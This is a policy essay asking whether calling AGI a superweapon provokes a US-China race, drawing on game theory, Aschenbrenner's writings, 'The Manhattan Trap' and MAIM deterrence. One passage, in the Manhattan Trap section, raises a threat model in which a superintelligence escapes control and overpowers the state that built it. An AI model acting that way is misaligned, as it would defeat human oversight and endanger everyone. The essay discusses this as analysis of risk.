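# Does declaring AGI a superweapon provoke the race it predicts?

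## What it means to declare AGI a superweapon

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Since 2024, some American officials, company leaders and analysts have publicly said that the first state to build it will gain a commanding lead over all others. Critics object that such statements frighten rivals, above all China, into hurrying, hiding their work or preparing sabotage, and so help cause the race that the speakers describe. Others reply that China would race whatever Americans said. Some analysts also think plain talk about the stakes can make the American and Chinese governments more careful.

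### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how much a system must be able to do. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), defines it as a system that equals the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The definition in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) covers only most tasks. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap could be as wide as the one between people and frogs.

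The military claim depends largely on AGI leading to superintelligence. AGI could do AI research, the improved AI would do that research faster, and this cycle (an "intelligence explosion") might quickly give the AGI's owner superintelligence. A state with superintelligence could automate most of its labour, outgrow its rivals economically and spend the surplus on weapons.

This path ends in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as enough of an advantage to achieve "complete world domination". Some analysts fear, more concretely, that very advanced AI might find and destroy a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. Either would remove the rival's power to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues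 cite writers who disagree. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even against a superintelligence, and others expect espionage to erase any lead.

The superweapon framing is the public description of AGI as a prize that gives the first state to build it this kind of advantage. A declaration is a public statement of this framing by an official, an adviser or a company leader.

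A race to AGI is narrower than ordinary commercial rivalry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count an actor as racing when its main reason for speeding up frontier AI is to reach AGI before somebody else does. A race also needs a finish line. They write that "there is no GDP race" because countries compete over growth indefinitely and nobody wins. A decisive strategic advantage provides a finish line because the losers can't catch up afterwards. Without one, the competition may still be fierce and expensive, but a country can survive coming second. For a government that believes AGI offers this advantage, the priorities are to avoid slowing its own laboratories and to slow everyone else's.

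Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. Each state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Only the order of the numbers matters. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

A declaration can't do much to a government that already sees the payoffs this way, since it will race anyway. But a government that prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, because it fears losing control of the technology, has reason to race only if it expects the other side to race. An American announcement that the race is on would matter a great deal to that government. Much of the disagreement about declarations is about which of these two governments China more resembles.

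### The American declarations

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest statement of the framing in his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He wrote that "superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The essay also forecast how China would behave, and it reportedly had influential readers in Washington.

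In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation does not mention a decisive advantage, but the comparison with the atomic bomb implies one. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a critique published by Obsolete the same day, pointed out that the commissioners had defined AGI both as AI "as good as or better than" humans and as AI that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". Those are very different achievements, so a programme aimed at both has no clear criterion for success.

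The Trump administration used the phrase "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Dominance here need not mean a superweapon. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, several of Trump's officials and advisers doubted that AGI was close. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that had proved wrong. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a claim about market share. A country can lose market share and win it back, so on the strict definition the plan describes a contest with no finish line, though a foreign reader could not tell this from the first sentence alone.

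Trump's own best-known line, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", is shorter and vaguer. It appeared in the press on 14 September 2026, and *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (Bolt, 2026) presented it as an answer to warnings of AI catastrophe. Trump had similarly told the broadcaster CNBC in July that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race". He didn't mention AGI or specify what the winner would gain in either remark, but news outlets added a gain when they paraphrased him. *Trump says US must win AI race* (IANS, 2026), from the Indian news agency, reported the July remark as a claim that the leading country would gain "a decisive global advantage". *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (Innocent, 2026) used the same phrase on 23 September to summarise Trump's position for readers of *The Sun* in Nigeria. Governments can check the original words, but their publics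 and probably many of their officials see the paraphrase instead.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

In an executive order on 29 September 2026, Trump directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in their letters, websites, reports and policy papers. The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the new term covers whatever federal law already defined as AI. The law defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set, so the new term would cover a spam filter.

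Trump's stated reasons were about image. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that a week earlier Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then put two names to a vote on his social media account, where "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The order also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress. It contains no claim that any technology will give the first state to build it a decisive advantage.

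But the change alters how older sentences read. On the administration's AI website, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, the opening of the 2025 plan now says the country is in a race for "global dominance in super intelligence". Under the official definition, this only replaces one noun in the old sentence, but to anyone who knows only the usual meaning, it announces a race to build machines that outthink all of humanity. The next line is much milder and says that whoever has the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits.

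Americans have also had trouble with the term. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies still used the old name, while Trump defended the new one as "a much more accurate term". Anyone counting American declarations from late 2026 has to check what the speaker meant by the term in each statement.

### Believing, saying and acting

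A government can believe AGI is a superweapon without saying so, say so without believing it, or act in ways consistent with that belief for other reasons. People arguing about declarations often fail to distinguish the belief, the announcement and the actions.

The Biden administration's beliefs and actions on AGI went further than its public statements. Transformer attributes the controls on chip exports to China, which began in October 2022, partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Much of what reporters later learned about Biden's priorities came from background conversations with his officials. The pattern partly reversed under Trump, whose administration talked loudly in public about a race even though several of its senior people did not expect AGI soon.

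Private interests make the statements even harder to interpret. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He may well have believed everything he wrote, but an analyst in Beijing can't easily tell whether the essay was a warning or an investment pitch.

A declaration and the policy that acts on it often appear in the same document. Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, describes America as in a race for "global technology dominance" in AI. It also set up a programme that joins 15 federal agencies with industry and the national laboratories, according to the government's site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. If China had stepped up its own efforts the following month, the timing alone could not have shown whether the order's language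 or the programme was the cause.

### The causal question

Whether a declaration provoked a rival therefore depends on whether the rival would have accelerated, hidden its work or prepared preventive action as much without it.

Deciding whether a statement provoked a race means imagining the statement gone and everything else left in place, including the export controls, the data centres and the AI models. This is difficult because a Chinese project that began in 2025 would have had several possible causes older than any of the four declarations. The chip controls, for example, came twenty months before "Situational Awareness". The size of the effect matters too, since a statement might bring a project forward by a year, or double its budget, without being the reason the project exists.

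Acceleration means putting more money, computing power and talent into frontier AI, or cutting back on safety work, to reach AGI first. Secrecy includes ending publication, restricting researchers' travel and concealing data centres. It is dangerous because of what the other side then imagines. Preventive action is sabotage or attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the risks of a race, and consider it especially plausible when the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination.

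The response a declaration encourages probably depends on how far a state is behind the leader. A warning that the winner takes everything gives a close rival reason to develop AGI faster, since it can hope to catch up. A state far behind would gain little from going faster, so the same warning gives it reason to consider sabotage.

Critics often call the framing a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Transformer ends on that charge. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that is false when first stated but causes behaviour that makes it true. Most declarations contain two beliefs, that AGI confers a decisive advantage and that China is racing. Only the second could be self-fulfilling, because it depends on decisions in Beijing, which a speech might change. The first depends on facts about machines, submarines and missile defences, which no speech will change. If China was already racing in June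 2024, American statements may have made the race worse, but they did not create it.

An accurate declaration can still do harm. Suppose AGI would give its first owner command over everyone else. If the American president says so, a rival learns both of the danger and that the US government has noticed the opportunity, and both are reasons to act. The same statement might change nothing if the rival's own scientists had reached that conclusion years earlier and assumed the Americans had too.

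If Fearon is instead right and no such advantage is available, the rival might dismiss the declaration as salesmanship, and it would do no damage. Or the rival might believe it, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Which of these happens depends on what the rival's leaders believed before they heard the declaration, and on whether they then did anything they had not already planned. Better knowledge of what AGI can do would not settle either question.

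## The case that the declaration creates the race

The American sociologist Robert Merton introduced the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy in a 1948 essay, and his main example was a bank run. A sound bank lends out most of its deposits, so it could never repay all its depositors on one day. If a false rumour spreads that the bank is failing, depositors who believe it rush to withdraw their savings, others see the queue and join it, and the bank fails. Merton noticed that whoever starts such a rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right all along.

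Merton thought wars could start in a similar way. When two governments are convinced that war is coming, they arm against each other. Each regards its own preparations as defensive, but the preparations help cause the war. Merton did not think such outcomes were inevitable. He pointed out that American bank failures became much rarer after the federal government began to insure deposits. Insured depositors have little reason to rush to withdraw their money.

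Critics of the superweapon framing describe much the same process, with governments in place of depositors. In their combined account, an American official or company leader says that the first state to build AGI will dominate the rest. Chinese leaders take this to mean that Americans consider AGI decisive and intend to have it first. Inside China, people who want a crash programme can quote the American claim in support, and they gain influence over colleagues who would rather use AI in factories or who want stricter safety rules. China concentrates its best chips and engineers in a few very large projects. American analysts see the new data centres, conclude that the warnings were correct, and ask Congress for a bigger American programme.

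### From race rhetoric to a "dangerous fiction"

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the risks of talking about an AI race as well as the risks of running one. They accepted that the rhetoric had a basis in fact, since research groups were competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. The dangers they considered included developers cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe the pursuit of powerful AI that would encourage collaboration.

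Talk of a race can do damage even if nobody is trying to build AGI. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that countries had less to fear from falling behind than from the perception of a race, which would "prompt everyone to rush to deploy unsafe AI systems". A defence ministry could, for example, rush to deploy an unsafe program for recognising tanks.

Some of the early talk came from Russia and China. *AGI: Racing and cooperating*, a set of lecture slides by Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world" and the Chinese government's stated aim of building a "first-mover advantage". A critic who chooses to begin the story with an American essay in 2024 leaves out these earlier statements, and some Americans would say they were replying to them.

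By 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh had reached a much stronger conclusion. His chapter "The most dangerous fiction" concerns a narrower story, that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to dominate the world permanently. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to Transformer, he calls it dangerous partly because it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 2018 he had treated race rhetoric as an exaggerated account of something real, but he later argued that the central statement about China is false, which is what Merton's concept requires. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke accepted that there was a race to AGI, but said that American companies were racing each other and using the prospect of Chinese AGI as their excuse.

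In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence but might feel compelled to if the race narrative took hold. They therefore want Washington to work on AI safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. For the claim that China might feel compelled, they cite Grace Werner's 2024 Palladium essay, *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*. Werner thought some company leaders sincerely believed that AI was a winner-takes-all contest and that an adversary's victory was the main threat. She warned them that China might act pre-emptively if it took the threat of Western domination seriously. Such action might be worse than an increase in research spending.

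### The Manhattan Trap

Someone who believes AGI will be decisive may not care whether saying so annoys Beijing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) addresses that reader by accepting, for the sake of argument, the case for racing to superintelligence. It concludes that the assumptions behind that case make the race self-defeating.

The case depends on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, through a jump in power too sudden for rivals to match and large enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments are rational and care above all about their own survival, and that they understand what superintelligence would do, because otherwise the United States would have no rival to beat.

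A government that understands what superintelligence means will see a rival's project as a threat to its existence, and may sabotage or attack it before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman find only a few ways for an American project to escape this danger. Rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, but the case for racing assumes they do. The United States might try to hide the project, but the data centres it needs would be too large to hide. Or rivals might leave the project alone because they expect to win, in which case they are close enough that the United States could lose.

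Even winning the race would be dangerous, because a machine able to overpower a superpower's army could also overpower the state that built it. The sudden growth in ability that would produce a decisive advantage is also the kind that makes losing control most likely, and racing leaves less time to prepare. Even if the machine obeys, the few people who command it have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the state has over its rivals. That makes a coup much easier, so a country that raced to save democracy from China could lose it at home.

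On these assumptions, a declaration seems to gain the speaker's country nothing, whether or not China has already noticed that AGI would be decisive. *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, an online essay, raises a related problem for people who accept that by racing they may create the race they feared. It is easy to win when only one side is running, but the lead may last only a year or two. The loser then catches up unless the winner has a plan for using the lead, and such a plan is what the loser fears.

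To explain how a race could be avoided, Katzke and Futerman assume that both governments prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, which they call a "trust dilemma". Inspections and satellite monitoring could then reduce each government's fear that the other will race, roughly as deposit insurance reduced the fear behind bank runs. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to the summary of *The Manhattan Trap*, doubted that governments have these preferences, because mutual restraint may be best for the citizens of both countries while racing alone remains best for the state.

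Even if the preferences are right, how easily a declaration could push a government into racing depends on the probabilities and payoffs involved. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If Beijing made the same comparison, a declaration that raised its estimate of American success from 5% to 20% would switch its decision from restraint to building. A declaration would have much less effect under the payoffs the paper uses to illustrate the trust dilemma. Those payoffs make mutual restraint so valuable that a state should race only if it is about 89% sure that its rival will, and few declarations could make a government that certain.

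### Words and programmes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mostly blame countries' actions for creating a race. They argue that a country that holds back makes its opponents substantially less likely to race, while a country that races may convince its opponents that they must race too or be dominated. Racing may also convince them, wrongly, that mutual restraint was never possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more confident that racing changes what opponents believe about their interests than that it changes the interests themselves. They base the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" on the observation that there was no race to AGI in 2025, when governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were giving away many of their best models. They take no position on whether a country should race if its opponent were certain to race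 regardless.

Katzke and Futerman also object chiefly to a government project, but they criticize its advocates too. They single out Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. Katzke and Futerman think such arguments give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security, even before anyone has built anything.

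Other writers blame the framing itself. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) that Washington has come to believe that whoever reaches AGI wins, and that this belief raises the risk of a conflict with China, possibly over Taiwan. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* blames people who warn that AI might destroy humanity. It says that by describing an all-powerful machine, they encourage nations to compete for control of it. If so, a safety researcher's warning can have the same effect as declaring AGI a superweapon, whatever the researcher intended.

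In Lawfare in May 2026, Arbel and Tokson criticized the race framing mainly for its effect on American policy. They argue that it rewards speed over caution and turns every policy choice into a race someone must lose. This harm would occur even if China ignored the framing, so it is a reason to drop the framing but not evidence that the framing provokes China.

Rendall and colleagues blame both the spread of the narrative and the Trump administration's policy of removing regulations to win the race. If speeches are the problem, officials could help at once by choosing their words better. But silence won't do much if the problem is the programme itself, and it may make matters worse, since Chinese intelligence would find enormous data centres that nobody had explained.

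### Where the chain is weakest

Chinese officials certainly hear American declarations, but how they interpret them is less certain, because advocates of racing seldom state the full claim. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes that these advocates typically don't use the term "decisive strategic advantage". Amodei's "robust military superiority" is milder, and he presents it alongside an offer to share AI's economic benefits. Chinese officials have to decide whether the offer or the threat is the real message.

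Chinese leaders must then believe what they hear, and there are two reasons to doubt that they will. First, Rendall and colleagues themselves say, citing "The most dangerous fiction", that politicians have seen no superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Second, Washington has allowed the chip company Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. Chinese analysts could draw the same conclusion and pay less attention to the speeches.

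The next step, that declarations help the advocates of a crash programme inside China, is the weakest, and there is almost no public evidence for it. The other steps leave public traces, such as speeches, construction sites and budget requests, but this one happens in closed meetings. It also requires more than a bank run does, because a depositor can withdraw money without asking anyone, while a Chinese official who wants a crash programme has to persuade the people who control the budget and the chips.

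Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the release of Trump's AI Action Plan, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The participant was in a position to know, and the remark concerns words rather than chips or data centres. But it is a single remark, reported second-hand, and it describes cautious people losing ground. It doesn't show that anyone used the opportunity to promote a crash programme.

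The critics' argument requires that China was not racing when the declarations began, because a self-fulfilling prophecy must start out false. Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear Chinese race in October 2026, more than two years after "Situational Awareness". That observation contradicts the American claim, but it also suggests that the declarations had not yet produced the Chinese acceleration the critics predict. Critics can reasonably answer that large programmes take years, or that the narrative has not yet taken hold in Beijing. Either answer turns their argument into a forecast, and none of these writers gives a date by which continued Chinese restraint would count against it.

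The critics' works share authors and sources, so they don't amount to several independent findings. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote the October 2026 paper with a third author. Both papers cite Ó hÉigeartaigh on China's intentions, and the Transformer article draws on research its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

The last step, in which Americans treat Chinese progress as confirmation, has the best support. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. David Sacks said that R1 showed the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right. But R1 was a company's product, and its release did not show that the Chinese state was racing to AGI. Americans who already believe in the race can find confirmation in ordinary commercial progress and speed up in response, even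 if China has not reacted to any declaration.

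## The case that rivals would race anyway

Many defenders of the American declarations think China would pursue AGI even if no American had ever mentioned it. They give four reasons: states have nobody to protect them, so they must keep up with each other's power; anyone can see that AI is important; companies build it for profit; and the Chinese Communist Party has ambitions of its own.

### Power without a protector

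The argument from power comes from structural realism, a theory that explains what states do by their situation rather than by their leaders or ideologies. Its founder, Kenneth Waltz, assumed that no authority stands above states and that states want to survive. John Mearsheimer added that no government can be sure what another intends. A profile of Mearsheimer from the think tank CNAS (2012) quotes him telling students that states have "no night watchman". A review of his main book in the magazine America (2002) explains his view that states in trouble can't count on rescue.

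A state whose rival might build AGI has to judge that rival by what it could do. If the American president promised to use AGI only for medicine, China would still have to prepare for American AGI, because a later president could drop the promise. Threats also change little, because a government that already plans for the worst learns almost nothing from them.

According to The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, structural realists agree that states must rely on themselves but disagree about whether a state settles for enough power or takes all it can get. Waltz held the first view and Mearsheimer the second. The difference matters for most weapons, because a China that wanted only enough power could accept having fewer aircraft carriers than the United States. It matters much less for AGI if the first state to build it gains a decisive strategic advantage, because then even a state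 that wanted only enough power could not accept coming second.

China has no more protection from other states than any other country does, but that doesn't determine which technologies its leaders consider urgent. In 2024 the physicist Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk, described his meetings with Chinese officials, investors and researchers. According to a summary that Obsolete reprinted, he found no Chinese race to AGI and no interest in one. The people he met did not think AGI was urgent, and they were confident that China could catch up within a few years if anything important happened. An American declaration might persuade them that AGI was urgent, even if it revealed nothing new about American intentions.

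### What Beijing can see for itself

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner predicts that the Chinese Communist Party will "wake up to AGI" as the evidence grows, without needing speeches to persuade it. The evidence he expects includes yearly leaps in capability, the first automation of software engineers, rapidly growing revenues, companies worth $10 trillion and computing clusters that cost $1 trillion. He expects the same events to alert the American government. He compares this to Covid-19. In February 2020 the trend was clear to anyone who extrapolated it, yet most officials did little. Within weeks, Congress had committed more than a tenth of GDP to the response.

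He also thinks China could start late and still compete. It had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so it could probably build larger data centres, and it could steal American algorithms. He wants the United States to plan for "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort", though he concedes that Beijing might prove incompetent or stifle AI with regulation. Planning for the worst can be sensible when a forecast is uncertain, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is right.

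If he is right, American silence would not stop China from noticing AGI. It would only keep American officials uninformed for longer and leave them less time to prepare. In *IV. The Project*, another chapter, he calls an American government AGI programme inevitable and says that "earlier seems better". The government would need a couple of years to protect the laboratories from spies, educate its officials and merge the companies' work.

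The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Aschenbrenner in June 2024, was less sure that Beijing would notice. He asked why a better coding assistant would lead a 60-year-old Chinese official to redirect the country's energy to data centres. He pointed out that plenty of businesses earn $100 billion a year and nobody stays up all night talking about them. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, thought that one or both governments could easily fail to notice until it was too late to act.

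Some later evidence supports Aschenbrenner. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. *2028* (2026), an Anthropic policy paper, quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared China to a fighter still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. The analyst was reacting to a product rather than a speech about world domination. But this is one analyst's reaction, and Anthropic chose it to support a call for urgent American action. Anthropic also announced the model and described its abilities, so even here it is hard to separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the talk about it.

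By Aschenbrenner's own account, the scale of China's effort depends on how important its leaders believe AGI is, and Americans can hasten that belief by talking. He told Patel that he probably wouldn't be discussing these things if the laboratories could resist ordinary industrial espionage, because "I wouldn't want to wake up the CCP more". He thought they couldn't, so he spoke up. In *Lock Down the Labs* he guessed that the Party was not yet "fully AGI-pilled", meaning fully convinced of AGI's importance, and so was not yet making its most extreme efforts to steal American secrets. Once it was convinced, he expected it to spend billions of dollars, employ thousands of people and perhaps send special forces.

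### Profit and ambition

Companies would have reasons to build more capable AI even if there were only one country. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, says that the prospect of great profits from automating mental work was a major reason for the industry's growth. The idea of using AI to dominate the future became prominent later. Aschenbrenner expects companies to borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres, and investors would have reason to lend this money whatever American officials said about China.

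Profit explains progress in AI better than it explains a race between states, because a company can make a fortune without being first. Hsu found Chinese people happy to let "crazy Americans" chase AGI while Chinese firms waited to copy the results and sell them for less, as the carmaker BYD had done to Tesla. Commercial firms also want foreign customers, whom a secret weapons programme doesn't need. The profit motive may ensure that somebody builds AGI, but it doesn't determine whether governments take over the work, hide it or use it against each other.

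One argument is that the Chinese Communist Party would want AGI for its own purposes. Aschenbrenner points to its repression of the Uyghurs and Hong Kong, its threats against Taiwan and its wish for a China-centred world order, though he admits he does not know its intentions. Anthropic adds that Beijing was investing heavily in its chip industry years before the American export controls, and that Chinese military strategists hope AI will help their forces overtake America's. American declarations since 2024 can't have created aims that already existed.

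However, a government can want power without wanting AGI. Obsolete compared the targets in China's 2017 AI plan with market forecasts and concluded that the targets suggested normal industrial growth. Mateusz also distinguishes leading in AI from seeking world domination and cites the scholar David Kang, who argues that China has historically wanted regional dominance without conquest. A government that wants a stronger country could spend its money on factory robots, drones or AGI. Its choice will depend partly on what it thinks AGI can do, and American declarations are claims about that.

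### Racing even if China reacts

Some advocates could accept everything the critics say about provocation and still want to race. Mateusz calls their position the "race optimality thesis". It holds that trying to build AI that confers a decisive strategic advantage is America's best way to make its values prevail, "even if it triggers an adversarial counter-reaction". It also depends on the claims that such AI is possible, that it would be good for the United States to have it first, and that the United States can build it soon enough to justify the investment.

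Mateusz observes that advocates more often say China would race anyway, meaning that American behaviour doesn't make much difference. This differs from the race optimality thesis, whose supporters may agree that American behaviour makes a great difference but still think racing is worthwhile.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on America's other options, including mutual restraint. Mateusz doubts that the United States can soon build AI powerful enough to justify the risk, because much stronger countries often fail to make weaker ones obey. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get the political results it wanted.

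Aschenbrenner's favourite example is the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war and had only 292 dead. That war shows how quickly better technology can defeat an army in the field, but a decisive strategic advantage requires much more. If AI can't provide one, Mateusz fears the race could end in a stand-off like the Cold War, with neither side in control and both better armed.

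The thesis is an argument for racing, but not for announcing the race. An advocate who thinks China's reaction would be harmful should want it to be small and late. Mateusz finds it ironic that an American commission publicly called for a new Manhattan Project, since the original was top secret. One answer is that a democracy can't secretly spend money on this scale. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and he thinks it should not be kept in ignorance as it was during the Second World War. In that case, the programme can't avoid some public argument about the stakes, or whatever China does after hearing it.

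### What the winner does next

The pseudonymous writer Gwern asks advocates of racing what they would do after winning. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races* he imagines that the United States has AGI a year before China. During that year, the United States could hack Chinese AI programmes on a massive scale, ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes, share the technology to placate China, or just enjoy fast economic growth until China catches up. Gwern wants advocates to say which option they would choose and why they are sure the government of the day would carry it out. He doesn't accept "ask the AGIs" as an answer, because their only workable suggestions may be things the government has already refused to do.

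Aschenbrenner gives the best available reply. He denies that China would necessarily catch up in a year. In an intelligence explosion, a year could separate a roughly human-level system from a vastly superhuman one, so the gap might grow. He would use the lead to make a deal with China. Once both governments can see that the United States and its allies will win, the allies would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on its own AI. His model is Atoms for Peace, the American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology, which he links to the later rules against spreading nuclear weapons.

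The danger is that China might attack before it accepts. Patel asked why a Chinese government that saw it was losing would not invade Taiwan or blow up an American data centre. Aschenbrenner replied that the United States would probably have to protect its data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation, which he called "a terrible option".

China might also refuse the deal and keep building if its leaders expected the United States not to attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that even massive economic and military advantages from AGI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival. Mateusz points out that the United States did not attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s, when it could have tried to stop a weaker enemy from catching up.

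Aschenbrenner's plan works best if China becomes convinced of the stakes only after the American lead is too large to close. If an official declares today that the winner will take everything, China gets the warning while it still has time to catch up or attack.

Other advocates of American leadership don't expect a final victory. Anthropic wants democracies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. It would presumably answer Gwern that the leader must keep leading, and it hopes a large lead would make safety talks with China more productive. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors, but its paper shows that someone can argue for staying ahead without promising a decisive strategic advantage. Beall (2025), in written testimony to the House of Representatives, also wanted to out-compete China commercially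 and militarily, but he thought the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and was open to a deal with Beijing if each side could verify it.

### Racing at all and racing hard

People who say that China would race anyway are usually talking only about whether it would race. A declaration could still make China race sooner, more secretly or with more military involvement. Zvi makes the related point that "there are levels of waking up". He notes that many people saw the Second World War coming, but the Allies mostly began their dramatic spending only after it had started. Britain and France would have rearmed eventually whatever anyone said in 1938, but doing so two years earlier could have changed the war.

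Aschenbrenner thinks that having a two-year lead instead of a two-month lead could decide whether the United States has time to make superintelligence safe. If declarations brought a Chinese programme forward by one year, they could halve a two-year American lead, even if China had been certain to start such a programme eventually. Aschenbrenner could answer that his warnings also bring American preparations forward, and that in 2024 the United States urgently needed to stop leaking secrets. The claim that China would race anyway doesn't settle whether the United States gains or loses overall, because that depends on which government reacts faster and more effectively.

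Declaring AGI a superweapon may affect China's methods more than its speed. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A frightened Chinese government can't use chips it can't make or buy, but it doesn't need many more chips to order more espionage, stop its researchers from publishing, give the army control of the best laboratories or prepare to sabotage American data centres.

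Sabotage and attack depend especially on what leaders believe. Like Rendall and colleagues, Karl Mueller worries, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that unfounded fears of a first strike could lead to an attack. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. China might start an AGI programme for profit or national prestige whatever Americans said, but American declarations could still lead to such an attack by convincing Chinese leaders that they could not survive coming second.

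## The case for naming the stakes and relying on deterrence

Some analysts agree that AGI could be decisive and want governments to say so plainly. They think the American government will be less likely to start an AGI project if it understands how the project would look to Beijing, and that a Chinese government that understands the stakes will watch for such a project and prepare to stop it. The same fear that critics of declarations worry about would then restrain both countries. Others put more trust in reassurance, and want the United States to take seriously how much power AGI might give it and to show that it would not use that power to destroy other states.

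### Mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the best-known argument for relying on deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They think a state that alone possessed superintelligence could threaten the survival of every other state. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to get there first, and expect the threat of sabotage to deter governments from trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already exists, because rivals could fairly easily hack data centres, or bomb them if hacking failed.

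Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fully accept the superweapon framing, yet they oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argue that its supporters assume China would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of a machine nobody controls, rather than act to prevent both. Katzke and Futerman had made much the same objection a few months earlier. A government that calls AGI decisive can say either that it must have AGI first or that nobody should have it alone. These are opposite intentions, but a Chinese official who hears the second still has to decide whether to believe it.

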